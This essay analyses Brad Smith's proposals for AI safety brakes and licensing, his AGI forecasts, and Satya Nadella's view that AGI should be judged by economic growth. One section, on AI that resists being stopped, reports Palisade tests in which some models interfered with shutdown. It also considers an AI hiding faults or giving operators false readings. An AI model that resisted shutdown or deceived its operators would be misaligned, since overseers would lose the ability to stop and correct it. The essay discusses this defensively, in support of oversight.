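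Smith supported the outline and repeated Microsoft's four requirements for safety brakes. He conceded that few AI systems yet had enough control over infrastructure to need them, but said this was no "excuse for delay". According to the hearing's official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025), he said brakes would help keep the threats people feared in the realm of science fiction. He called licensing "indispensable" in some high-risk cases but said it could not deal with everything. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, would still have to approve new drugs and would need to understand AI to do so.

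Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether a company would need the license to train a model, to sell it or to use it. Smith said it should mostly be a license to deploy. He compared it to aviation, where the government certifies a new Boeing airplane before United can fly passengers in it. This was narrower than the proposal in Microsoft's paper, which was for a license to "develop or deploy" a powerful model. Under Smith's version, a company might be able to train a dangerous model without a license, and a thief could steal it before any regulator had approved it. But Smith suggested that developers might have to tell a regulator when they began and finished a training run.

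Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Congress did not turn the outline into law. AGORA's database entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, which summarizes a copy from September 2024, lists it as only a proposal. In late 2026 Smith again asked for an emergency brake, this time one that would give government the legal power to halt the release of dangerous models.

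Montana came close to requiring something like Smith's brake. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would have required any company using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI and return control to people "within a reasonable amount of time". The company would also have had to consider what a shutdown might disrupt, and to test a plan for running the infrastructure without AI. The bill was better than Microsoft's proposal in this respect, since on the hypothetical grid it would have meant keeping the conventional software ready and regularly practicing with it.

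Legislators then removed the shutdown requirement, as MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reported. The law they passed (Montana Code Annotated, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system*, 2025) requires only a reasonable risk management policy, which the company can write after it starts using the AI. A company could therefore comply without having a working brake.

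The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is closer to what Smith wanted. It requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems with a "stop" button or something similar that leaves the system in a safe state. High-risk systems include AI safety components in the supply of electricity and water. The European Commission had proposed the stop button in 2021, two years before Smith's proposal. The act gave companies at least two years to comply with this requirement.

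Microsoft later sounded a little less committed to licensing. The text of its 2023 paper called for "new regulations and licensing" for powerful models, while the text of the British edition of *Governing AI* called only for "new regulations". But a chart in the British edition still included a license, so the omission may have been an editing choice and not a change of policy.

### Misuse, other models and AI that resists being stopped

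A safety brake depends on a known company operating the AI and wanting to stop it when something goes wrong. This is usually true of a power company, but not of a criminal who uses AI to attack one. The brake on the power company's AI would not stop the attacker's AI.

Microsoft proposed limiting misuse by adapting the "know your customer" rules that banks follow to prevent money laundering. In sensitive cases, the company providing a model or the computers it runs on would have to check who was using it. These checks could stop some attackers, but not those with a convincing false identity or a copy of the model on a private computer.

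The brakes also would not apply to most AI outside infrastructure. A program that writes software or searches the internet for a company would not need a brake, even if it could damage other companies' computers. The licensing proposal would cover only those systems that used the most powerful models.

Smith himself described a difficult case to Senate Judiciary Committee members at the hearing. A university researcher might release a small model that did only four things well, one of which could help someone create a dangerous virus. The model would be far less capable overall than GPT-4, so a license requirement for only the most capable models would not cover it. Smith called this a "conundrum" and said Microsoft was trying to build protections into its data centers that would also work on models other people had released. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, pointed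 out that even a very large model fits on a USB drive. Once someone has a copy, they can run it in a data center without such protections.

Microsoft's paper raised the possibility that an AI more capable than people might get around its brakes. It cited tests by the Alignment Research Center, a research group independent of the developers, which found that GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude were not capable enough to evade human oversight or become hard to shut down. The tests were reasonable evidence about the models of early 2023, but they did not show that a brake would work on a more capable model. Microsoft acknowledged the need for continued testing and relied on its licensing proposal to deal with future models. In 2025, the research group Palisade Research found in tests that some leading models sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down, even after being told not to.

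The proposal is weakest where it relies on the AI system to detect its own unintended behavior. This makes sense for an accidental fault, such as a broken sensor, but a system working against its operators could ignore or hide the problem. The separate program on the hypothetical grid would be safer, because it would block a dangerous order regardless of why the AI gave it. The data center's switch would also help, as long as the AI could not control the switch or keep running elsewhere.

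Neither switch would help if nobody realized it was needed. A capable AI might keep its orders within every limit while giving the control room false information, or persuade the supervisor that a warning was a mistake. Operators could reduce this danger by taking measurements from instruments the AI cannot alter. They would still have to test the brake against an AI that was trying to defeat it, which Microsoft's four steps did not explicitly require.

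In November 2023 Smith ruled out superintelligence within the next twelve months. But infrastructure can remain in use for decades, so a brake designed for a 2023 model might later have to stop a far more capable one. Operators would need to retest the brake whenever they replaced the model.

### Are narrow rules worth having, and do they favor large companies?

Safety brakes can still be a good idea despite these gaps. A power company has a regulator and a control room, so an inspector can visit, disconnect the AI and check that the power stays on, without deciding whether the system is AGI or estimating the chance of human extinction. A law against "dangerous AI" would cover more cases, but companies and courts could argue for years about what it meant. Blackouts can kill people even when an ordinary software error causes them, so brakes could be worth their cost even if superintelligence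 posed no threat.

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor who testified alongside Smith, warned the senators about "half measures", steps that are necessary but not sufficient and can make people think they have done enough. Safety brakes could have this effect if legislators treated them as a general answer to catastrophic risk, but Smith did not present them that way. He also proposed licensing, the only part of his proposal that would have applied to powerful models before anyone connected them to anything dangerous.

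Licensing also drew the most criticism. GeekWire, a technology news site, wrote on the day of the launch that licensing requirements could protect established companies from competition. Microsoft had nearly 350 employees working on responsible AI, and few competitors could afford anything similar. If complying with the license cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), it would take 0.01% of revenue at a company with $200 billion in annual sales and 40% at a startup with $50 million.

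One reply is that startups like this rarely develop the most powerful models. Altman had said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, so anyone who could afford to compete with it could probably afford the license too. This is a good argument as long as the license applies only to frontier models. If regulators kept the same computation threshold while computing became cheaper, the license would gradually apply to smaller companies, including many whose models were no longer unusual.

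Smith had anticipated the criticism in his launch speech. He admitted that Microsoft operated at every layer of the proposed system, since it makes applications, develops models and runs data centers. But he said startups could still build applications and any company could operate its own data center. He later told the Senate that a license should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies could get one.

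The criticism is more convincing when applied to data center licensing. A small water company could build and license its own data center, but renting space from Microsoft or one of its competitors would probably be cheaper. The rule meant to provide a second brake would therefore bring those companies more business. A regulator could reduce this advantage by setting simpler requirements for a data center that runs only one water system, since a failure there would affect far fewer people than a failure at a large cloud provider.

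## Smith rules out superintelligence within a year, November 2023

On November 30, 2023, six months after he proposed safety brakes, Smith told reporters in Britain that there was "absolutely no probability" of AGI in the next 12 months. He said it would take "years, if not many decades", but that the time to focus on safety was now. Martin Coulter, who covered the remarks for Reuters, wrote that Smith had ruled out super-intelligent AI, but Smith's own phrase was "this so-called AGI, where computers are more powerful than people". AGI usually means AI that only has to match people. Smith did not say how much more powerful than people the computers would have to be.

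The reporters were asking because OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman on November 17 and taken him back within days, and Reuters had reported that a dangerous discovery played a part in the dismissal.

### Altman's removal and the Q* report

Tong, Dastin and Hu (2023), in *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*, cited two people familiar with the matter who said that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the dismissal, warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. One of the two said that some employees saw a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") as a possible breakthrough in the search for AGI. Given a lot of computing power, the model could solve math problems at the level of grade-school students. This suggested that the model could reason, because a math problem usually has only one right answer and plausible wording is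 not enough to solve it.

The evidence for a dangerous breakthrough was weak. Tong and colleagues had not seen the letter and could not check what Q* could do. Their sources called the letter one of many grievances. A few days later, Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* reported that the board had never received such a letter. Both reports could be true if the researchers wrote a letter that never reached the board.

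When reporters asked Smith whether a discovery like this had contributed to Altman's removal, he said, "I don't think that is the case at all." He said the board and others had disagreed, but not fundamentally over a concern of that kind. Smith was not neutral, because Microsoft had announced during the crisis that it was hiring Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman, as Good Morning America recounted, and it needed customers to trust products that ran on OpenAI's models. He also probably knew the board's reasons only secondhand, since the directors had acted without warning their main partners.

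Later evidence mostly supports him. The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents for a committee of OpenAI's new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had lost trust in Altman and did not remove him over concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI commissioned the review and published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check how the firm reached this conclusion. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, also described a loss of trust. According to Fortune (2024), she said Altman lied to other directors to push her off the board after she co-published a paper that rated Anthropic's approach to safety above OpenAI's. At least one quarrel was therefore about safety, but Toner's complaint was about Altman's honesty, not a dangerous model.

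Smith was right that Q* was not a sign of imminent AGI, but the researchers excited about it had good reason to be. Reuters reported in July 2024 that the project had continued under the name Strawberry, and in September OpenAI released the result as o1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering.

### The 12-month forecast

No system came close to AGI by November 30, 2024. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scale that runs from level 1, "Emerging", to level 5, "Superhuman". To reach level 2, a system must do as well as the median skilled adult at most tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a paper that summarizes the scale, puts the general-purpose systems of about 2024 only at level 1. Smith's forecast was therefore correct even if AGI only has to match human ability.

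It was also an easy forecast. None of the prominent forecasts discussed below put AGI within a year, so being right does not show that Smith understood the technology especially well. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. Smith's 0% scores a perfect 0, and a more cautious forecast of 2% would have scored 0.0004, which is practically the same.

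Smith's phrase "absolutely no probability" was too strong. Nobody could have known the chance was zero, and he gave no argument for it. "Very unlikely" would have reassured the reporters almost as well.

### "Years, if not many decades"

Smith's longer forecast is hard to get wrong, because it covers everything from about 2025 to the end of the century. But "if not many decades" suggests he thought a long wait was quite possible, and AI researchers at the time would mostly have agreed. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023. Their combined answers put the chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

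The 2047 date is less reliable than it looks. Researchers asked to name a year for a given probability reached 50% after 17 years, while those asked to name a probability for a given year reached it after 34. When Grace and colleagues asked a similar-sounding question about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. In a similar survey a year earlier, the 50% date for all tasks was 2060. Smith could fairly have cited the survey as evidence that "many decades" was a respectable view, but not that it was reliable.

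People who ran AI companies expected a shorter wait, though often for something less demanding:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023 that in "two or three years" a model might seem like a generally well-educated person, even after an hour's conversation. He thought AI that could take over most AI research or transform the economy might come later.
- Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, expected AGI around 2028, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* from October. He meant a machine that can do the kinds of cognitive things people typically do.
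- Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, gave it five years on the day before Smith spoke. Business Insider's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says artificial general intelligence will be achieved* (2023) reported that his AGI only had to be "fairly competitive" with a normal person.

The closest match to Smith's "more powerful than people" came from Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, whose *Governance of superintelligence* (OpenAI, 2023) called it "conceivable" that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. That is much sooner than many decades, but "conceivable" could mean a chance of 5% or 50%. All these executives were raising money or selling chips, and a short forecast helps with both. Smith was trying to reassure people, so he had a reason to prefer a long one.

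Some Microsoft researchers had sounded more excited than Smith. In March 2023 Microsoft Research published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 155-page paper about an early version of GPT-4. According to Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023), the paper called GPT-4 "a significant step towards AGI", which it defined as broad intelligence at or above human level, including reasoning, planning and learning from experience.

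The paper relied largely on striking examples. When the researchers asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, GPT-4 suggested arranging the eggs in rows on the book and laying the laptop on top. When they removed the horn from a unicorn that GPT-4 had drawn in computer code, the model put it back. Such examples show that a model can do something once, but not how often it fails. In a New York Times article republished by the Khaleej Times, Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University called the paper an example of companies turning research papers into "PR pitches". Sap pointed out that the researchers acknowledge in the introduction that their approach is subjective and informal. Outsiders could not repeat the tests because the public version of GPT-4 was less powerful.

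The paper is consistent with Smith's view, since a significant step toward AGI could still leave decades of work, but it makes his "many decades" harder to accept without an argument. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, said he was at first "very sceptical" of GPT-4, then felt frustration and "maybe even fear". If GPT-4 could surprise the people who studied it most closely, nobody at Microsoft had good reason to be confident about the next thirty years.

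### The long forecast in late 2026

Three years later, Smith's "years" has proved right, and "many decades" looks much less likely than it did. AI has improved quickly at mathematics, for example. In November 2023, Q* was reportedly solving problems at the level of grade-school students. By July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students.

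But a model can excel at mathematics and still fall short of people elsewhere, so the verdict depends on the definition.

| Definition or test | Met by late 2026? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seems like a well-educated person for an hour (Amodei) | Probably | The best models can discuss most subjects at that level |
| Does the cognitive things people typically do (Legg) | Disputed | No agreed test covers the whole range |
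| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Probably not | The strongest results are in software and mathematics |
| Does every task better and more cheaply (the 2023 survey) | No | Every task includes physical work, such as wiring a house |
| "More powerful than people" (Smith) | Unclear | True of some fields, but Smith did not say how many would count |

Legg said he would accept a machine as AGI if it passed a very broad set of tests and people who deliberately looked for gaps could not find any. In May 2026 nobody had such a set of tests. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) found that existing tests did not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with human performance. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has suggested that some models may already have reached a kind of AGI. Her evidence, according to *Pathways to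 AGI* (2026), is that Claude writes code about as well as Anthropic's top engineers. This is impressive, but coding is only one kind of work, and Anthropic has an interest in a definition of AGI that the models it sells meet.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) proposed a more practical check in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for RAND, an American research organization. They wrote that planners should rethink long forecasts if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

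Outsiders can look for the first sign by giving models long projects. In March 2025 the evaluation group METR measured software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. It found that the length of tasks leading models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months over six years. The second sign is harder for outsiders to see, because AI companies are best placed to track how much of their research AI does. Sarma and colleagues warned that competition and fear of regulators could make companies reluctant to share these figures, and that outsiders' estimates would be far less reliable.

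Other forecasts have also moved closer. Sarma and colleagues found that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s. Legg now distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can do what most people typically do, from full AGI, which could also develop new scientific theories. He gives minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years after it, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Smith's longest estimates could still be right, because physical work or skills that current tests miss could hold AI back for a long time. But plans made in 2023 that relied on "many decades" would need to be revised.

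### Why a small chance this year can be a large one over a decade

Smith's view that safety work should start at once is consistent with his 12-month forecast, as the 2023 survey helps show. Spreading the survey's 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 evenly over about four years gives 2.5% for the first year. The chance then rises by 40 percentage points over the twenty years to 2047, or 2 points a year, so it reaches 22% by the end of 2033. Someone who accepted these figures would have thought AGI very unlikely in 2024 but still seen a better than one-in-five chance of it within ten years.

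Ten years is also not much time to prepare. The European Union took at least five years to go from proposing a stop button to requiring one. If a government starts on a law when AGI is probably a year away, and the law takes five years, the law will be four years late. Sarma and colleagues compare preparing for AGI to military planning, in which governments prepare for a war over Taiwan or an attack like the one on September 11 even if they think it unlikely.

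Engineers can start too early on protections for a system that does not exist yet, because they may guess wrong about how it will work and waste their effort. This is a good reason to begin with measures that are useful anyway, such as the safety brakes Smith called for again in Britain.

Smith had made a similar case in August. Taylor (2023), in *Microsoft president Brad Smith warns A.I. could be weaponized*, wrote that Smith wanted people to stay in control of "superintelligent machines", but the remarks she quoted were about more ordinary AI. Smith told CNBC that every technology could become "both a tool and a weapon", and that any government, army or company using AI to automate something like critical infrastructure needed people who could slow it down or turn it off. He also warned office workers not to let AI do their thinking, and told them to read and edit the slides it made before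 presenting them. Presenters can do this because they know the subject and have time to check. Editing would work much less well for AI that is "more powerful than people", since the person checking might not be able to tell whether the work was right. Smith's advice was sensible for the AI of 2023, but he did not explain how people would keep control of the AI he expected later.

### Nadella on AGI arriving quickly

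Nadella seemed less concerned with when AGI would come. In June 2023 Steven Levy of Wired asked him whether he shared Altman's belief that AI would reach AGI. Windows Central's *OpenAI's GPT-4 helped Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella live a childhood dream* reported his reply that he was "much more focused on the benefits to all of us". Nadella, who grew up in India, told Levy he was haunted by how late the industrial revolution had reached the places he came from. He said he was not at all worried about AGI arriving, even quickly, because it would mean abundance for 8 billion people.

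Nadella and Smith could both be right, since AGI could be far off and an early arrival could still be welcome. But in his answer Nadella assumed that people would stay in control of AGI, which Smith wanted laws to ensure. He also assumed that the benefits would spread, but his own example, the industrial revolution, suggests otherwise, because it made some countries rich generations before others. AI may spread faster because it is software, but people still need electricity, an internet connection and enough money to pay for it. The owners of the best systems could also keep much of the gain.

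## Nadella's proposal to judge AI by economic growth, February 2025

In 2023 Nadella expected AGI to bring abundance for 8 billion people. By February 2025 he wanted to see some of that abundance before anyone claimed to have reached AGI. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast he said that "us self-claiming some AGI milestone" was "nonsensical benchmark hacking", and that the real benchmark was "the world growing at 10%".

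Microsoft was earning $13 billion a year from AI, and at its current rate of growth that would become about $130 billion in four years. Patel asked about this revenue and what Microsoft would do with so much intelligence. Nadella answered that the first thing to look at was gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces.

By "us" Nadella meant AI companies, including his own. He was objecting to companies deciding for themselves what AGI is and then announcing that they have built it. At the time, OpenAI's board could still do this under the company's contract with Microsoft. A month later, in a talk to the Seattle venture capital firm Madrona, transcribed in *Inside Microsoft’s AI Bet* (2025), he also called AI tests "saturated", meaning that the best models already score close to the maximum, so little can be learned from the scores.

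### From the Industrial Revolution to 10% growth

Nadella's argument starts with slow growth in rich countries, which he put at about 2% a year, or zero after inflation. He said he was not an economist, and the second figure was wrong. The 2% that economists usually quote already excludes inflation, so rich economies were still growing, though slowly.

He then said that anyone who makes the common comparison between AI and the Industrial Revolution should expect "that Industrial Revolution type of growth". This is a fair demand, although Britain's economy grew far more slowly than 10% a year during the Industrial Revolution.

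Finally, Nadella said most of the gains should go to the companies that use AI. The whole economy grows if hospitals, banks and factories all produce more with the same staff. But if only chip makers and cloud companies grow, their customers are paying for AI without getting much out of it. He thought the technology industry would "be fine" if most of the gains went to its customers, since companies that profit from AI will buy more of it.

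Nadella was less clear about how much growth would be enough. He mentioned 10%, 7% and, for rich countries, 5% after inflation, and then settled on 10% for the world. In the talk that Madrona published, he said AGI would have arrived when the developed world was growing at 10%.

| Growth rate | When Nadella proposed it | Time for the economy to double | Compared with recent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
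| 5% after inflation in rich countries | February 2025 | About 14 years | About two and a half times as fast |
| 10% in rich countries | March 2025 | About 7 years | About five times as fast |
| 10% in the whole world | February 2025 | About 7 years | About three times as fast |

The last two rows assume that he meant 10% after inflation, but he did not specify whether he did. The 7% may have been the 5% with 2% inflation added back.

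These tests can produce different results in the same year. Rich countries produce roughly 60% of the world's output. If they grew at 5% and everyone else grew at 4%, the world would grow at 4.6%, less than half the 10% Nadella asked for. For the world to reach 10% with rich countries growing at 5%, the other countries would have to grow at 17.5%.

### Patel's case for spending ten times as much

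Patel replied that if Nadella believed 10% growth was possible, Microsoft was spending too little. In a world economy of about $100 trillion, 10% growth adds $10 trillion a year. Patel asked why Microsoft was spending $80 billion and not $800 billion, since a shortage of computing power might hold that growth back.

"That is correct," Nadella said, but he did not accept the conclusion. He said that building data centers and hoping for customers was not enough, because at some point "supply and demand have to map". He therefore watched Microsoft's revenue from inference, the running of trained models for customers. He did not need revenue to match spending at every moment, but he wanted to see earlier investment producing current sales before he invested more, "maybe exponentially".

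Patel objected that Microsoft had backed OpenAI in 2019, before there were any products to sell, and that the builders of the early railways had not waited for ticket revenue. "There was a lot of money lost," Nadella answered. When Patel argued that even a chance of such growth could justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars, Nadella said that new computing capacity had to be able to serve customers as well as train the next model.

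Nadella also expected other companies and governments to build too many data centers. Microsoft leases data centers as well as building them, and he was "thrilled" that it would be leasing in 2027 and 2028, because overbuilding would lower prices. Cheaper computing could also create new demand. He said Microsoft had sold little database software in India when customers needed their own servers, but its cloud business there became much bigger because customers could rent a small amount at a time.

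Nadella could have given Patel a stronger answer by using his own view of who should gain from AI. If most of the gains go to users, an investment can be excellent for the world and still be bad for Microsoft. The world economy already grows at about 3% a year, so 10% growth would add about $7 trillion a year beyond the usual amount. Suppose Microsoft could collect 2% of that (an invented figure), or $140 billion a year. Data center equipment lasts about five years, so Microsoft would take in $700 billion on $720 billion of extra spending, before paying for electricity and staff. It would lose money even if the boom were certain. If the chance of a boom were one in ten, the expected revenue would be only $70 billion.

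Microsoft's caution also had a downside. In Dwarkesh Patel's second interview with Nadella, in November 2025, the industry analyst Dylan Patel said Microsoft had stopped work on several data center sites in the second half of 2024 and that competitors had taken some of them. He had expected Microsoft to have 12 to 13 gigawatts of capacity by 2028, but now expected about 9.5. Nadella said he had not lost faith in demand. He wanted data centers in more countries and did not want to fill them all with one generation of chips that would soon be out of date.

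By then Microsoft was short of capacity. Nadella had explained why two weeks earlier in BG2's *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella*, a podcast with Sam Altman. Microsoft lacked enough buildings with power, so it risked having chips it could not plug in. Altman was sure a glut would come eventually, but neither man would say when. Nadella's warning about overbuilding may still prove right, but in 2025 the shortage was the more immediate problem.

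In his talk to Madrona, Nadella said that a company that spends $100 billion on data centers has to make roughly $100 billion a year from them, and that its customers have to get several times that in value. He argued that this is impossible without "broad spread economic growth".

AI companies could justify very large investments and contribute to broad growth without reaching Nadella's 10%. Suppose customers need to get three dollars of value for every dollar they spend on AI. The company's $100 billion then requires $300 billion of value, or 0.3% of the world economy. In November, Dylan Patel expected the largest cloud companies to spend $500 billion in the following year, which by the same reasoning would require $1.5 trillion of value. Even if they had to add another $1.5 trillion every year, world growth would rise from about 3% to about 4.5%.

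### New tasks for people, and the comparison with horses

Near the end of the February interview, Patel said he still could not tell whether Nadella thought "AGI is a thing". Patel used "AGI" to mean a system that could automate anything a person can do on a computer.

Nadella objected that this kind of work, which he called cognitive labor, is "not a static thing", and gave the example of a manager who stops sorting email and reviews drafts instead. Patel asked whether AI would ever be able to review the drafts too. "It may," Nadella said, but then "there will be a third thing". He argued that tools had changed cognitive labor before, so he saw no reason to fear that all of it would disappear.

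Patel answered by comparing people to horses, which are still useful on terrain that cars cannot cross, but nobody is going to employ millions of them again. The United States had more than 25 million horses and mules in the 1910s and only about 3 million by 1960. Earlier inventions had not hurt horses in this way, and railways even created work for them hauling goods to and from stations. That changed when engines could do nearly everything a horse did for less money. Patel was asking whether people's long history of finding new work would protect them, since a similar history had not protected horses.

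Nadella replied that people had valued this "very narrow" kind of labor for only about 200 years. Even if AI and quantum computers did much of the research on new materials, he said, people would still have many other things to do. He asked why powerful thinking machines could not exist alongside people who kept their own "cognitive agency".

This is a reasonable answer to someone who fears that life will lose its purpose, but Patel's comparison was about employment. Suppose AI can review a contract for $2 as well as a lawyer who needs an hour to do it. The lawyer can then charge little more than $2 an hour for that work. Nadella later said that the price of tokens halves every three months. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data by which AI companies measure and sell their models' output. If the price of the contract review fell as quickly, it would be 12.5 cents after a year.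 The lawyer can move to a new task, but that protects the lawyer's wages only until AI can do the new task as well and as cheaply.

Nadella had given a better answer earlier in the interview. Patel had argued that 10% growth would depend on something like AGI, because the sums involved were closer to total human wages, about $60 trillion. Nadella responded that democracies could not stay stable if capital earned a return and labor did not. Society would have to value work differently, perhaps paying more for physical therapy and less for some of today's office jobs. Unlike horses, people can vote to tax the owners of machines, and they may prefer to have another person treat them. But Nadella described what a stable society would need without offering evidence that societies would manage it in time.

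### From 10% growth to "social permission"

Nadella's later remarks still centered on economic growth, but he gradually stopped citing the growth figure. On October 28, 2025, the day Microsoft and OpenAI announced their new contract, he appeared on the technology show TBPN. According to TBPN Digest's *Satya Nadella live on TBPN* (2025), he said that he and Altman agreed the term AGI had become "nonsensical" because people had redefined it so often. He preferred to call current AI "jagged", a term he took from the researcher Andrej Karpathy, meaning that it is excellent at some tasks and surprisingly poor at others.

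On the BG2 podcast three days later, host Brad Gerstner said Nadella had stated on Microsoft's earnings call that nobody was close to AGI. Nadella neither confirmed nor corrected Gerstner's account. He said that AI would keep getting more capable and that the real goal was to get those capabilities to people and organizations. He also wanted AI to become so cheap that it was "the real driver of GDP growth all around", but he did not say how much growth he expected.

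In the November interview with Patel, Nadella described a much slower path to growth. He said that the Industrial Revolution's economic growth had appeared only after 70 years of diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and households. AI might do in 20 or 25 years what had once taken 70 or even 150. Companies would first have to change how they work, and his favorite example was the business forecast. Before personal computers, a multinational company's offices faxed their numbers to one another and someone compiled them in a memo, perhaps just in time for the next quarter. The whole process changed once someone could email a spreadsheet for everyone to edit.

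This plausibly explains why useful technology takes time to affect GDP. It also makes growth a poor way to tell when AGI has arrived, since a system built in 2027 might not produce the required growth until the late 2040s. In February, Nadella had presented 10% growth as the moment that mattered, without mentioning that it might come decades after the invention.

In the same interview he said that in the meantime Microsoft would treat the computing power for its own AI research as a research expense and increase that computing power regularly, possibly tenfold every couple of years. The rest of its spending would depend on demand. This partly answers Patel's challenge from February, because Microsoft could bet on future breakthroughs without building ten times as many data centers for customers who may not come.

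Nadella made a political version of the argument at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 20, 2026. He told Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, that AI had to do "something useful", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026). If it did not improve health, education, government and business, he said, "we will quickly lose even the social permission" to use scarce energy for it. He had also spoken of "social permission" at Madrona, where he said companies would earn it for their investments through productivity gains that showed up in economic growth.

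The Davos standard is much easier to meet. Nadella's example of a useful result was a successful drug that reached the market sooner because AI had sped up its clinical trial. Such a drug could help many patients but have almost no visible effect on GDP. His new standard also sets no numerical target, so people who disagree about whether AI has justified its electricity use have no agreed way to settle the question.

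Nadella improved the growth argument in one respect when he told Fink that much of the growth then visible in rich countries came from capital spending. He called this a "narrow point in time calculation". Building a data center adds to GDP even if nobody uses it, so a country could grow faster during an AI construction boom without its hospitals or factories benefiting. Nadella wanted growth that came from using AI, and said a "telltale sign" of a bubble would be if people talked only about technology companies.

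Press coverage emphasized the warning, as in The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026) and PC Gamer's *Microsoft CEO warns that we must 'do something useful' with AI* (2026). Both headlines are fair, but Nadella also said he was "much more confident" that AI would spread faster than earlier technologies and raise productivity around the world. He was telling other business leaders to use AI more, which Microsoft also needs them to do.

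### Did Nadella disbelieve in AGI or only dislike the term?

Patel's summary of the February interview listed "Why he doesn't believe in AGI" among its topics. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, came to the same conclusion after the November interview. It relied mainly on Nadella's answer about a model that learns on the job. Patel had imagined copies of one model doing every job in the economy and combining everything they learned, and asked whether the company that owned the model would leave Microsoft behind.

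Nadella agreed that a single model that was everywhere, saw all the data and kept learning would mean "game set match". But he did not expect this to happen in every industry and country at once, because customers were already using several models. This forecast about competition is compatible with the belief that several companies will build AGI. A commenter on the post similarly argued that although people have general intelligence, an employer who could copy workers cheaply would probably not fill every job with copies of one brilliant person.

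The post also claimed that Nadella said no when Patel asked whether Microsoft could ever have an AI on its board. He did not say no in the transcript. He called it "a great example" and avoided the question by talking about an AI assistant that keeps meetings on topic.

Other coverage treated Nadella as a critic of the AGI label. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"* presented the February remark as a call for real growth instead of hype. After the November interview, Windows Central wrote that he was more interested in AI's effect on the real world than in AGI as a goal.

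This second reading fits more of what Nadella said. In March 2025 he gave a formula for "when can we say AGI has arrived", which would be odd if he thought it never would. In November he told Patel that Microsoft would build a "world-class superintelligence team" and described AI agents that would work for companies with complete autonomy. Patel also suggested to him that AI might take a while but that the people who talked about AGI would be right in the end. Nadella did not dispute this and went straight on to how Microsoft should invest, which is weak evidence that he agreed.

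But Nadella's doubts went beyond his dislike of the word. He told Patel that the "march towards superintelligence" still needed "five, six, seven, eight breakthroughs", so he evidently did not think it was close. He also said in February that AI always leaves people with a "third thing" to do, which would mean that no machine will ever automate all cognitive labor, however capable it becomes. That remark is the best evidence for calling him a disbeliever, though it applies only to the very demanding definition of AGI in Patel's question.

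## Whether economic growth can show that AGI has arrived

Nadella's proposal assumes that AGI would make the economy grow much faster, and soon enough for growth to show that it had arrived. Economists disagree about how much AGI would speed up growth, and earlier inventions took decades to change the economy.

### How 10% compares with past growth

The number of years an economy takes to double is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of 1 plus the annual growth rate. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, and one growing at 10% doubles in about 7 years. After 35 years, the faster-growing economy is about 28 times its original size.

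Nadella took his benchmark from the Industrial Revolution, but growth then was very slow by modern standards. British output per person grew by 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870, according to Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*. It therefore took 170 years to rise 2.3-fold, which would take under nine years at 10% growth. Because the population was also growing, total output grew faster, but probably at no more than 2% or 3% a year even in the best decades.

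Broadberry argues that Britain stood out because its economy rarely shrank. In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, Crafts and Mills (2016) found no trend growth per person before the 1660s, then two accelerations, one before the Industrial Revolution and one after it. Growth did not reach 10% during the Industrial Revolution, so a 10% threshold would have missed it.

Later inventions did not produce 10% growth either. Average income in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, while electric light, engines, antibiotics and computers arrived. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which summarizes an article by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, suggests that the economy may have needed all these inventions just to keep growing at 2%.

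Some countries have grown at about 10% a year for long periods, as China did for much of 1980 to 2010. They were catching up by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere. Rich countries have much less to copy, so 10% growth there would be better evidence of a new technology.

### How AI could speed up growth without limit

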